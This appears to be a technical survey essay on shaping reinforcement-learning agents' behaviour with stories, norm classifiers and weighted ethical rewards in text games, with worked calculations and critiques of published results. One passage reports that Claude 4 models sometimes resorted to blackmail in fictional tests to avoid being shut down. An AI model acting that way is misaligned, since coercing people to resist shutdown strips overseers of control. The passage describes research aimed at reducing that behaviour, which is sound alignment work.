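The appendix to *Story Shaping* gives the discount factor used in training as 0.9, so the second row describes what the agents were learning to maximise. With that discount, the 16-step route loses about 61 per cent of the value of a win. If the other averages are rounded in the same way, the value of a win falls from 2.95 to 1.57 in Shopping and from 1.27 to 0.75 in See Doctor. But the reported scores are undiscounted, so the first row applies to them. Peng and colleagues took the 0.9 from an earlier text-game agent along with several other settings, so they probably didn't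 choose it to reflect how much it matters to be at work on time.

The longer routes alone do not prove that the optimal policy changed, because the agent may have learned a policy that is not optimal. The calculation is the reason to think the optimal policy did change. If the agent lost the bonus again at the end, as in the conversion by Forbes and colleagues, the short route would stay optimal at γ = 0.9 however large b was.

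### Facts that the agent can lose and regain

The assumption that matched triples only accumulate may not hold. A record of having drunk coffee can stay in the graph for the rest of the game, but the agent's location changes. In the sample of Zork play that Ammanabrolu and colleagues print, each move replaces the triple for the player's location with a new one. Triples for carried objects can also disappear and return, since a player can drop a sword and pick it up again.

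Peng and colleagues write that they count only edges (triples) added "during the current round of the game". In their example, an agent already in the kitchen earns a bonus for drinking coffee there but not for being there. If a round is a single turn, an agent that left the kitchen and came back would add the kitchen triple again, and neither the paper nor its appendix rules out a second bonus.

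If the agent got the bonus again each time it returned, it could end up going in circles, as the bicycle did. Suppose the agent is in the kitchen, seven steps from winning, with γ = 0.9. The discounted value of winning is then 2.66. Stepping out and back in delays the win by two steps, which lowers that value by 0.50, but adds a bonus worth 0.9b. The agent gains from the trip whenever b is above about 0.56. The same is true after every return, so it would never go to work.

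This did not happen in the tests. In the example above, the detour for breakfast and a shower needed a b of 1.40, well over the level at which the loop becomes worthwhile. Yet the agents took long routes and won every game of 9:05. Perhaps regaining a triple adds no bonus. But the one-sentence story for 9:05 names no room, so its graph may have contained no location to regain, or the agents may never have discovered the loop.

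*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) later states the rule explicitly. Its method compares the steps of an agent's failed attempt with those of a successful attempt by the same agent. A matching step earns credit only if no earlier step has matched the same position in the successful attempt. The method uses a record of play instead of a story, but the same rule would prevent the loop in Story Shaping.

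### An adventurer, a thief, a bum and a thug

For a second set of experiments, Peng and colleagues built a role-playing game in LIGHT, a platform for fantasy text games. The player starts in Simple Town and wins by reaching the Meadow, which again gives a score of 5. The researchers wrote a story for each of four characters and trained an agent on each story.

Twenty-nine people then read pairs of transcripts, one from an agent trained on the named character's story and one from an agent trained on a different character's. They had to pick the agent that was playing the named character.

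| Character | What happens in the story | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventurer | Arms himself and takes treasure from the Dungeon | 62.50% | 15.62% | 21.88% |
| Thief | Takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from the Sermon Hall | 58.06% | 19.35% | 22.58% |
| Bum | Takes the donations from the Town Square | 64.71% | 23.53% | 11.76% |
| Thug | Kills a watchmaker who cheated him | 72.73% | 12.12% | 15.15% |

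All four differences were significant, and all four agents won every test game. The readers recognised the thug most reliably.

In the thug's case, a small story bonus is enough to change the optimal policy. On the game's map, the direct way to the Meadow takes five moves and passes through the Sermon Hall, where the watchmaker is. Hitting him adds one step. Without discounting, attacking him and walking past are both worth 5 before the bonus, so any bonus makes attacking optimal. At γ = 0.9, walking past is worth 3.28 and attacking is worth 2.95 plus 0.9b, so attacking is optimal only if the bonus b is above 0.36. If the story had the thug examine the watchmaker instead, the same bonus would teach the agent to examine him.

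So the method, like Quixote, teaches whatever the writer of the story put in it, and Peng and colleagues propose it both for aligning agents with social norms and for creating game characters. The thug scored as high in the game as the adventurer, so anyone who had expected the story to teach good behaviour could not have told from the score that it had not.

The number of triples matters too. The adventurer's story names eight objects to collect, while the thug's has one victim. With the same bonus for each triple, the adventurer has far more to gain from staying in character, simply because his story contains more things.

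### Stories written by ChatGPT

The people who wrote these stories knew the games. To test stories from a writer who did not, Peng and colleagues gave ChatGPT a game's opening description and asked what it would do to reach the goal. Its replies included things that are not in the games, such as a cup of coffee in 9:05 and a directory of shops in Shopping.

In Story Shaping, the agent never matches the triple for an impossible event, so it misses that bonus but can still earn the others in the story. In Quixote, an event that the agent could not perform would block every later event on its branch, so Harrison and Riedl deleted events that matched no action.

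The agents trained on ChatGPT's stories won every test game. In a new group of 34 readers, 71 per cent judged that the agent with the story showed more common sense in 9:05, against 14 per cent for the agent without. The split was 63 to 25 per cent in Shopping and 83 to 17 per cent for the adventurer. These three differences were significant, but the thief's, at 57 to 29 per cent, was not. The results also include a significant split of 65 to 12 per cent for the thug, but that label may be a mistake. According to the appendix, the thug was left out because ChatGPT would not write a violent story, and the appendix has a story for the bum instead.

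ChatGPT's replies were also longer than the human stories. In one Shopping reply, the narrator visits the bank, browses, tries things on, buys the clothes and then has a coffee. The game ends as soon as the player has the clothes, but the graph doesn't record the order of events, so an agent can have the coffee first. Without discounting or a step cost, the optimal policy is to do everything in the story that the game allows before finishing, so the agent takes longer to finish when the story includes more of these actions.

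### Later agents trained on characters

The same group later trained agents that could play more than one character. In *Thespian*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) set the rewards by hand for tighter control, instead of using the automatic triples, and describe the result as equivalent to Story Shaping. The agent can still do the rewarded acts in any order. Playing the role is now the main goal, because the reward for reaching the final room is smaller than any of the rewards for acting in character.

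When they trained an ordinary agent on the thief's and the adventurer's rewards in alternate pairs of games, it tried to collect all the rewards whichever character it was supposed to be, as one would expect if it was in effect maximising a mixture of the two. Their own agent receives the character as an extra input and keeps separate estimates for each character, so it can learn one policy for each reward. It did about as well in both roles as agents trained for only one.

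Cui, Peng and Riedl (2024), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds*, again used stories, adding the roles of hunter and hoarder to those of adventurer and thief. They combined the four trained agents with an untrained one so that the combined agent could learn new roles quickly. Its best version reached the maximum score of 47 in 19 of 20 runs.

The appendix to Story Shaping prints each story next to the acts that earned a reward, which shows what the conversion loses. The thief kills a fisherman for a pearl and stabs a graveyard keeper in the back, and hitting each of them is rewarded. He also stays away from a priest because a knight is nearby, but this earns no reward because the list includes only acts he performs. Hitting a bug is one of the hoarder's goals, even though he steps on it by accident in the story.

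These games are open-ended, meaning that the world itself sets no goal. If the task reward were zero everywhere, every policy would be optimal for the task, and a story could only break ties between them. Preserving the optimal policy would then mean little, because the agent's only goal would come from the story. The thief with the pearl is close to this case, since its only task reward is a small one for reaching the exit. The theorem is useful when there is a task reward that someone cares about, which these games hardly have.

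*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It trains a language model to plan a book's next chapter and rewards plans that make the real next chapter easier to predict. The reward comes from a story, but the task is also to write that story.

### Stories and personas without a reward

Language models have already been trained on many stories, and these can affect what agents built on the models do even without a story bonus. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote three investigation games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. All three games had the same stages and the same four kinds of action. They ran three models, including GPT-4o, with ten personas each, for 1,890 sessions in all.

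The subject of the game explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how the models gathered information as the persona did. The models talked to people most in the medical game, read documents most in the computer game and ran tests most in the detective game. The extra reading was associated with more success, but the extra talking and the extra testing were each associated with less success in two of the three models. No one had added a reward here, so there is no potential to look for, and the theorem does not protect against this kind of influence.

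Wang and colleagues also found that a persona carried over from one game to another mainly when its description pointed to a concrete action. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" led to more talking in every game, while one that preferred the big picture had no consistent effect. Story Shaping has a similar limit, because a triple has no effect unless the agent can do something that matches it.

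Researchers can also give an agent a character by changing how it chooses actions, without changing its rewards. *Persona Dynamics* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on descriptions of personality traits that GPT-4 had expanded from questionnaires. As the agent played, the classifier rated each possible action −1, 0 or 1 for how well it fitted a trait, and the agent added a multiple of that rating to the action's Q-value. Over 15 text games, agents steered towards openness to experience scored 6.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for agents without steering and 4.4 for agents steered away from openness.

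## Goofus and Gallant: story norms applied to the choice of action

Lim and colleagues gave their agent a character through policy shaping, which means they changed how it chose actions without changing its rewards. Riedl and Harrison, who designed Quixote, had used policy shaping four years earlier to make agents behave properly, taking their standard of proper behaviour from a children's comic strip.

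### A comic with a label on every sentence

*Goofus and Gallant*, which appears in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situations. Gallant always does the right thing and Goofus always does the wrong thing, so researchers don't have to label the behavior in each sentence as right or wrong.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) describes several classifiers trained on text from the strip, some of them built on the language models BERT and XLNet. Each classifier takes a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" and labels the behaviour as proper or improper.

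In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), the same group reported that the classifier was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic, and 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text. The agents described below used a classifier trained only on the comic, although two of their three games involve situations the comic does not cover.

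Quixote's stories had no moral labels, so it rewarded drawing a gun in the same way as arresting the robber. The Goofus and Gallant comic marks which behaviour is wrong, and because both boys face the same situation, a classifier gains little from learning that some topics are good and others bad.

But the comic's sentences lack the order that Quixote's stories have. "He left the shop with the medicine" describes proper behaviour if he has paid and theft if he hasn't. Quixote's trajectory tree records whether the agent has paid, but the classifier receives only the sentence.

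### Two places to put the norm

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to guide agents in small text games. Each agent had two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor scores every available action, and the agent picks one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor learns to favour actions with higher estimates.

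Game commands such as "aid" are too short for a classifier trained on sentences, so 50 online workers wrote fuller descriptions, and the researchers kept three for each action. When the agent has to choose, the program picks one of the three at random and passes it to the classifier. The classifier gives one score for how proper the action seems and another for how improper, and the difference between them is the norm score.

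The policy-shaping agent, GG-shaped, multiplies the actor's score for each action by the norm score and chooses according to the products. It then learns from the game's unmodified reward.

Al Nahian and colleagues compared this agent with one that ignored the norm and two that put the norm in the reward. GG-pos multiplied the game's reward for the chosen action by the classifier's "proper" number, and GG-mix multiplied it by the norm score. Ng and his co-authors showed that multiplying all rewards by one positive constant preserves the optimal policy, but here the multiplier varies from action to action, so the optimal policy can change. Neither formula can reward a kind act for which the game gives no reward, because zero times any number is zero.

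### A playground, a robbery and a post office

The task conflicted with the norm in different ways across the three games. All three ran in TextWorld, a framework for building text games. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times in each game.

In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, puts it on, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. The child can also help teammates or interrupt them, but the task requires neither, so the task and the norm do not conflict. Every agent learned to earn the maximum game reward. About 40 per cent of the actions taken by GG-pos and GG-shaped counted as normative, while the agent without the norm learned that such actions were unnecessary.

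That 40 per cent is hard to interpret because Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it was not needed for the task and did not make the player fail. Taken literally, that definition includes making fun of a teammate. The reward formula for GG-pos gives no bonus for optional acts, so the agent may have been idling rather than acting kindly.

In Superhero World, the player has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. The short route is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. The longer route is to do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. Every agent again earned the maximum score, but the one without the norm preferred the violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time, and GG-shaped took it more often than not. As in *Story Shaping*, the scores do not account for the extra steps in the longer route.

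In Clerk World, a post office clerk earns rewards for finding and stamping forms, but each time the clerk helps or talks to a customer or the coworker, one form chosen at random becomes worthless. The agent without the norm scored highest. It hardly ever helped, and neither did GG-pos or GG-mix. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm's reward did not make up for the lost forms, but the multiplication is a simpler explanation, because helping earned no reward to multiply. GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest score.

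The classifier was unreliable in all three games. Al Nahian and colleagues list its average ratings for 36 actions, of which it rated only five as more improper than proper: beating the informant, and walking north, south, east and west. It rated making fun of others as clearly proper. Judged by the gap between its proper and improper ratings, it rated shooting the robbers slightly better than persuading them to surrender.

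The wording of the descriptions also affected the agent's choices, as it did in Robbery World. When GG-mix trained in Superhero World with one fixed set of descriptions at a time, it strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets and mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third.

### One choice in numbers

The toy errand, with γ = 0.9, shows how policy shaping affects a single decision. The actor's scores and the norm scores below are invented.

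| | Grab the medicine | Join the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable task return | 9 | 8.1 |
| Actor's score | 3 | 2 |
| Probability without the norm | 73% | 27% |
| Norm score | 0.5 | 2 |
| Product of the two scores | 1.5 | 4 |
| Probability with the norm | 8% | 92% |

The first row is unchanged. There is no added shaping reward, so stealing is still the optimal policy for the task. But this agent joins the queue 92 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected task return from about 8.76 to 8.17.

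Policy shaping can change how an agent behaves while preserving its optimal policy. A potential-based reward preserves both, so an agent that learns well still steals. The 1999 theorem concerns which policy has the highest return, and it does not apply to an agent that uses something other than return to choose its actions.

Since the task reward is intact, a designer can also measure how much of it the agent gives up by behaving well, which is 0.59 per errand in this example. Quixote's published reward mixes the task with the stories, so it does not show this loss.

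The published formula, which multiplies the scores, works as intended only when the actor's scores are positive. Subtracting 4 from both of the actor's scores gives −1 and −2. Without the norm, the probabilities are still 73 and 27 per cent, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the products are now −0.5 for stealing and −4 for joining the queue, so the agent steals 97 per cent of the time. Adding the norm score, as Lim and colleagues added their personality rating, avoids the problem. The agent would then join the queue 62 per cent of the time with either pair of actor's scores.

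### Penalties, restricted choices and mixed policies

Other researchers used larger games and other sources of norms. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 text adventures with moral labels. They compared subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every immoral action with policy shaping, which applies the norm to the choice of action instead. Policy shaping prevented many more immoral actions, even when both versions used the correct labels rather than a classifier's guesses. A penalty of 0.5 fails whenever an immoral action leads to more than 0.5 of extra reward, so a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap. They also point out that rewards have an advantage because they can depend on what an action led to, while policy shaping has to judge the action beforehand.

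In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) restricted an agent's choice of commands. Their agent, GALAD, picks from a short list proposed by a small language model. They trained that model on records of people and programs playing other games. They used Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, to rate how harmful each recorded command was, and gave commands rated more harmful less weight in training. One of Delphi's five data sources was a collection called Moral Stories. GALAD then learned from the game's reward alone, so it looked for the best policy among the commands it was likely to be offered. If the best policy in the full game needs a harmful command, GALAD will rarely be able to follow it.

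In the annotated adventures, GALAD earned 3.76 per cent of the available score, with a harm score of 1.26. Adding policy shaping changed these to 3.54 and 1.33. Adding a penalty to the reward instead changed them to 2.45 and 1.53, which is worse on both measures. All these agents completed so little of the games that the results mostly concern the opening scenes.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, waited until training was over. They trained agents on nothing but the points in ten text games, and only then brought in classifiers that detect stealing, killing, deception and other violations. These had learned from labelled scenes in other games and were right about 89 per cent of the time on average. The agent's final policy is a weighted mixture,

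π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_norm(a),

where P_task is the trained agent's probability of choosing action a, P_norm is the probability the classifier would give it, and α sets the balance.

Suppose the trained agent would steal the medicine with probability 73 per cent and the classifier would allow it with probability 2 per cent. At α = 0.5, the agent steals 37.5 per cent of the time. That rate can't rise above 51 per cent, however much the task rewards theft. In Pharmacy World, by contrast, a long enough queue or detour makes stealing optimal again. But the mixture can't rule theft out, and an agent with five such opportunities in a game would pass up all of them only about one time in ten.

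The table shows scores as percentages of the available points, and violations relative to an agent that acts at random. Each mixed agent tried to avoid one kind of violation, and its row shows the average across kinds.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
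| Norm penalty on choices during training | 27.65 | 105.70 |

At α = 1, the agent ignores the game and scores no better than chance. It still avoids the violation it is steered away from, and agents steered away from killing killed about half as often as the random agent. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the older one in the last row, which lowers the Q-values of harmful actions during learning. But by their own figures, the older method achieved most of the reduction and lost only two points, while the mixture at α = 0.5 lost fourteen.

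Pharmacy World suggests why the timing could matter. An agent trained only to get home quickly never learns to visit the bank, because it can steal instead of paying. If a classifier discourages theft only after this training, the agent reaches the pharmacy with no way to pay. If the classifier is used during training, theft is rarely available as a shortcut, and the agent can learn from the task reward alone that fetching money gets it home sooner. Unlike Quixote's reward, a classifier that rates one action at a time gives the agent no reason to go to the bank, because going there is neither kind nor unkind.

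Mixing after training is useful because anyone can adjust it without retraining the agent, but they can also adjust it to increase norm violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' preferences for agents trained with the norm penalty, violations involving deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of agents trained on points alone. Al Nahian and colleagues had warned that someone could do the same to their own agents.

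### Stories as training text

Companies that build language models now use stories more directly, as training text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. The researchers suspected that in such situations the models fell back on what they had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave.

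They therefore had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a model to predict the next word in these stories, and then trained it on general conversations. The model received no reward for any story, and none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

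Unlike a comic caption, these stories include the character's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence in a related experiment that reasons matter. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, in situations much like the tests, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They are less sure what makes the stories work, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

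Other results are less favourable to fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Adding documents in which AIs chose well in similar scenarios cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. These documents included news articles, research papers and short pieces of science fiction. Full-length stories were much less effective, including versions of classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues suggest that long stories consist mostly of plot and scenery, and that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

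In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about badly behaved AIs and one on neither. They then trained all three by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, but they were indistinguishable on average in realistic tests as agents.

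Stories used in this way change a model's starting policy, much as a story potential changes the starting Q-values that experience later replaces. Language models do not explore every alternative, so their starting policy may last longer, but later rewards can still change it. In Anthropic's experiments, the effect of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

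## Rewards sized to make the ethical policy optimal

Policy shaping changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the task reward. Other methods add to the reward, as Quixote does, but keep the ethical reward separate from the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many systems add ethics as a second reward or as a penalty for unethical acts. When the two rewards are separate, a designer can work out how large the ethical reward must be to make the ethical policy optimal.

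### A bonus for acting as people do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same example as Quixote, in which a robot robs a pharmacy because it is rewarded only for getting the drugs. They cite Quixote but object that stories may lack the detail to teach something like driving. Their method, ethics shaping, uses records of what people do in each state, whatever their goals. It assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time.

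From these records, a program estimates the probability that a person would take each action in a state. It also converts the agent's Q-values into probabilities, with higher values giving higher probabilities. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(s) = Σ P_agent(a) × ln( P_agent(a) / P_human(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions available in state s. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the action earns −c₁ × D. If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to, the action earns +c₂ × D. All other actions earn only the task reward.

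The bonus therefore changes as the agent learns. Suppose that in the toy errand, where theft is worth 9 and queueing 8.1, people queue 95 per cent of the time. At first, the agent's values give theft a probability of 71 per cent, and the divergence is 1.54. If c₁ and c₂ are both 0.3, theft loses 0.46 and queueing gains 0.46, which together just exceed theft's lead of 0.9. But as the two values converge, the agent's probabilities approach 50 per cent and the divergence falls to 0.83. The two adjustments then total only 0.5, so theft is still worth more. For queueing to be worth more, c₁ and c₂ must add up to more than 0.9/0.83, or about 1.08.

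This bonus is not a difference between potentials, so Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee for potentials that change during training does not cover it. Wu and Lin do not give a rule for setting c₁ and c₂, and they report the results for the values that performed best.

### Babies, cats and lane changes

In the first experiment, Grab a Milk, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and must fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Stepping onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet, but neither effect changes the task reward.

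The shortest trip takes 18 steps, nine in each direction, and there are 48,620 ways to order them. All these routes have the same task return at every discount factor because they are the same length, whereas a slight discount would break the tie in the toy errand. The bonus can therefore steer the robot towards crying babies and away from quiet ones without reducing task return.

The bonus can also override the task. A shortest route never turns back, so it may miss some of the crying babies, and a detour to reach them adds at least two steps. With the bonus, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more, and it learned the task about as quickly as without it. These results are what we would expect if the bonus only affected the choice between equally short routes, but they do not rule out an occasional detour.

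The robot comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin generated the human data with a random walk that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with probability 0.95. The simulated people reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot could learn a route that passed several. All the human data came from rules of this kind, so the experiments do not test whether real people's behaviour is a good guide.

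The other two experiments involve driving on a road with several lanes. The reward is -20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lie in some lanes, and the car usually has more than one way to avoid them. The bonus greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit without noticeably changing its task reward or its collisions.

In Driving and Rescuing, the car picks up an elderly person by driving through their position, so it has to be in their lane. With the bonus, the car rescued many more people but received slightly less task reward. Wu and Lin attribute the loss to the extra lane changes, since each one gives up the 0.5 reward for driving straight. If a rescue needs a lane change that the task does not, a bonus large enough to produce the rescue overrides the task reward.

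Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, reuse the room of babies but replace the human data with a language model, which judges the possible actions from the standpoint of five families of moral theory. A program combines the judgements into a shaping reward. A second term penalises the agent for diverging from the policy it has already learned for the task. Wu and Lin instead use divergence to pull the agent towards human behaviour.

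### The smallest weight that is enough

In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) lists Quixote and ethics shaping among systems that reward ethical behaviour. He points out that earlier work of this kind simply adds weighted ethical rewards to the task reward, which does not guarantee that the agent will learn to behave ethically. This matters for rules that allow no exceptions, such as his example that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it.

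His method, ethical embedding, starts with three rewards. R₀ is the task reward, R_N is a penalty for breaking a moral norm, and R_E is a reward for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher expected return from R_N, and none has a higher one from R_E. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy with the highest task return that any ethical policy can achieve. The agent learns from the weighted sum

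R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

and the problem is to find a weight w at which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight exists in any finite environment that has at least one ethical policy. An unethical policy always earns less from R_N + R_E than an ethical one does, so it becomes worse overall once w is high enough, however well it does at the task. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a largest weight needed to make any of the unethical ones worse, and any w above it is enough. No ethical policy exists if the most praiseworthy course of action requires breaking a norm, because then no single policy can maximize both R_N and R_E.

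To find the smallest sufficient weight, the algorithm first finds every policy that is optimal for some value of w. Plotted against w, the total return of each policy is a straight line that starts at its task return and has its ethical return as its slope. The ethical-optimal policy has the steepest line, so it eventually overtakes all the others. The last one it overtakes is the policy with the second-highest ethical return among those the algorithm found. If V₀ and V_e are the task and ethical returns of the ethical-optimal policy, and V₀′ and V_e′ are those of the runner-up, the weight must satisfy

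w > (V₀′ − V₀) / (V_e − V_e′).

The thesis illustrates this with the Public Civility Game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at another pedestrian, throw it aside where it hits nobody, or push it to a bin. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching work and −1 for any other step. It also receives an ethical reward of −10 for hitting the pedestrian and 10 for using the bin.

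| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for the pedestrian | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Throws it aside safely | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The threshold of 0.7 is (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4. A second version of the game uses ethical rewards of 1 and −1 and has a threshold of 7, so in both versions the bin has to be worth at least 7 points. With a weight of 7.1 in the second version, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin, and its returns settled within 1,500 episodes.

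This is an overriding change, and the agent gives up 87 per cent of the task return it could have had. Most of that loss comes from discounting. The published task returns match routes with three, four and five steps, each with a reward of −1, before the agent reaches work, at the thesis's discount factor of 0.7. Without discounting, the task returns would be 17, 16 and 15, and a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. A designer who changes the discount factor therefore has to recalculate the weight.

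### Too little weight and too much

A weight just above the threshold leaves little room for error. At w = 0.71, the total return is 2.294 for using the bin and 2.27 for throwing the rubbish aside, so an agent whose estimates are off by 0.03 could still litter. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds only once the agent has learned a close enough approximation of the optimal policy.

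A larger weight widens the gap, but Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, warn that too large a weight can prevent agents from learning their own task. They adapt the method to a game in which several agents gather resources and should help one another survive. The game is far too large for the exact calculation, so they first train agents that always put the ethical reward ahead of the task, and use their behaviour as a reference. They then run a binary search for the lowest weight at which agents trained on the combined reward learn that behaviour. Because both steps rely on trained agents, this version lacks the exact method's formal guarantee.

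*ROSARL* (2023) takes a similar approach to safety. It bases the penalty for entering an unsafe state on the environment's diameter, roughly how many steps apart its states can be, and on how much control the agent has over what happens. A program estimates this penalty during training from the agent's value estimates, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows the effect of a weight that is too small. Its agents play Craftax, a survival game in which cows and other harmless creatures are an easy source of food. Killing one is worth roughly 2.5 points of return. With a penalty of 10 and a weight of 0.1, each killing subtracts only 1 point, and the agent killed at least one creature in 76 per cent of episodes, compared with 95 per cent without a penalty. The largest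 weights nearly eliminated killing but lowered the average game score from 37 to about 31.

Singh and colleagues also argue that good conduct in one episode does not make up for harm in another. They trained an agent whose game points counted only if it had killed at most one creature in the episode. It killed more than one in 0.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 13.8 per cent for the agent with the weight of 0.1. The two agents' average scores were similar, at 34.2 and 35.3.

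The reward used for this result has the same structure as the one in Pharmacy World. At each step, the agent earns the change in a value calculated from its points and violations so far, and it keeps the total when the episode ends.

### A reputation that scales the task reward

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) presents the Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment, which shrinks the task reward of an agent that breaks norms instead of adding a separate ethical reward that would have to be sized. The designer writes the safety and legal rules, and the program replaces any action that would break one with the nearest permitted action. A model learns the social norms from data. The agent can break these norms, but doing so damages its reputation.

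The reputation ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A serious violation reduces it to 0. After each step that follows the norms, it rises by

α(e^ρ − 1) + 0.001,

up to the maximum of 1. The rise is slow at first and then accelerates, and a smaller α makes recovery slower. If the task reward on a step is positive, the agent receives ρ times that reward. If it is negative, the agent receives 2 − ρ times it, so a step that normally costs 1 costs 2 when the reputation is 0. The reputation is part of the state, because the agent could not otherwise predict its rewards.

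Varys and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid of 49 squares, nine of which are grass. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, every other step earns -1, and the social norm is to keep off the grass. They compare three routes.

| α | Steps to recover from 0 to 1 | Shortest route, over the lawn | Longer route, partly over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
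| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

At α = 5, an agent on the shortest route arrives with a reputation of 0.26, so it receives 26 for the goal instead of 100. The route around the lawn is worth 67 whatever α is, because an agent that takes it never loses reputation. A designer can therefore lower α until that route is worth the most and then stop, much as one would raise w in ethical embedding.

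Varys and colleagues conclude that the route around the lawn is optimal when α is 1.2 or less, but their table leaves out agents that wait. An agent can cross the lawn by the shortest route, step back and forth six times on the squares beyond it, and enter the goal once its reputation is back to 1. At α = 1.2, this has a return of about 70, compared with 67 for the route around the lawn. Its return is also higher at α = 1. Ethical embedding avoids this kind of mistake because its algorithm compares the ethical policy with every policy that could be optimal.

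Scaling the reward has an advantage over adding to it. If the designer multiplied all the task rewards by ten, every return in the table would grow tenfold, so the ranking would stay the same, while the weight in ethical embedding would have to be ten times as large.

The second test is a simulated road junction, where an agent has to give way to a car with priority. The task reward favours speed, and the social norms concern how sharply drivers accelerate and brake. Varys and colleagues took these norms from simulated drivers, who cleared the junction in 217 to 225 time steps. With α at 10 or 0.5, the agent took about 200. With α at 0.1, which makes recovery take 45 steps, it took about 225, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from that of the simulated drivers. An agent with only the written rules accelerated aggressively and finished in 150. One with only the learned norms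 finished in about 160 by not giving way.

### A sufficient penalty for Pharmacy World

In the worked example from Pharmacy World, the smallest base value at which buying beats theft is 5/7. This is the smallest sufficient weight only for a choice between those two routes. Rodríguez Soto's method would also have to account for every other route and make the one with the highest ethical return optimal.

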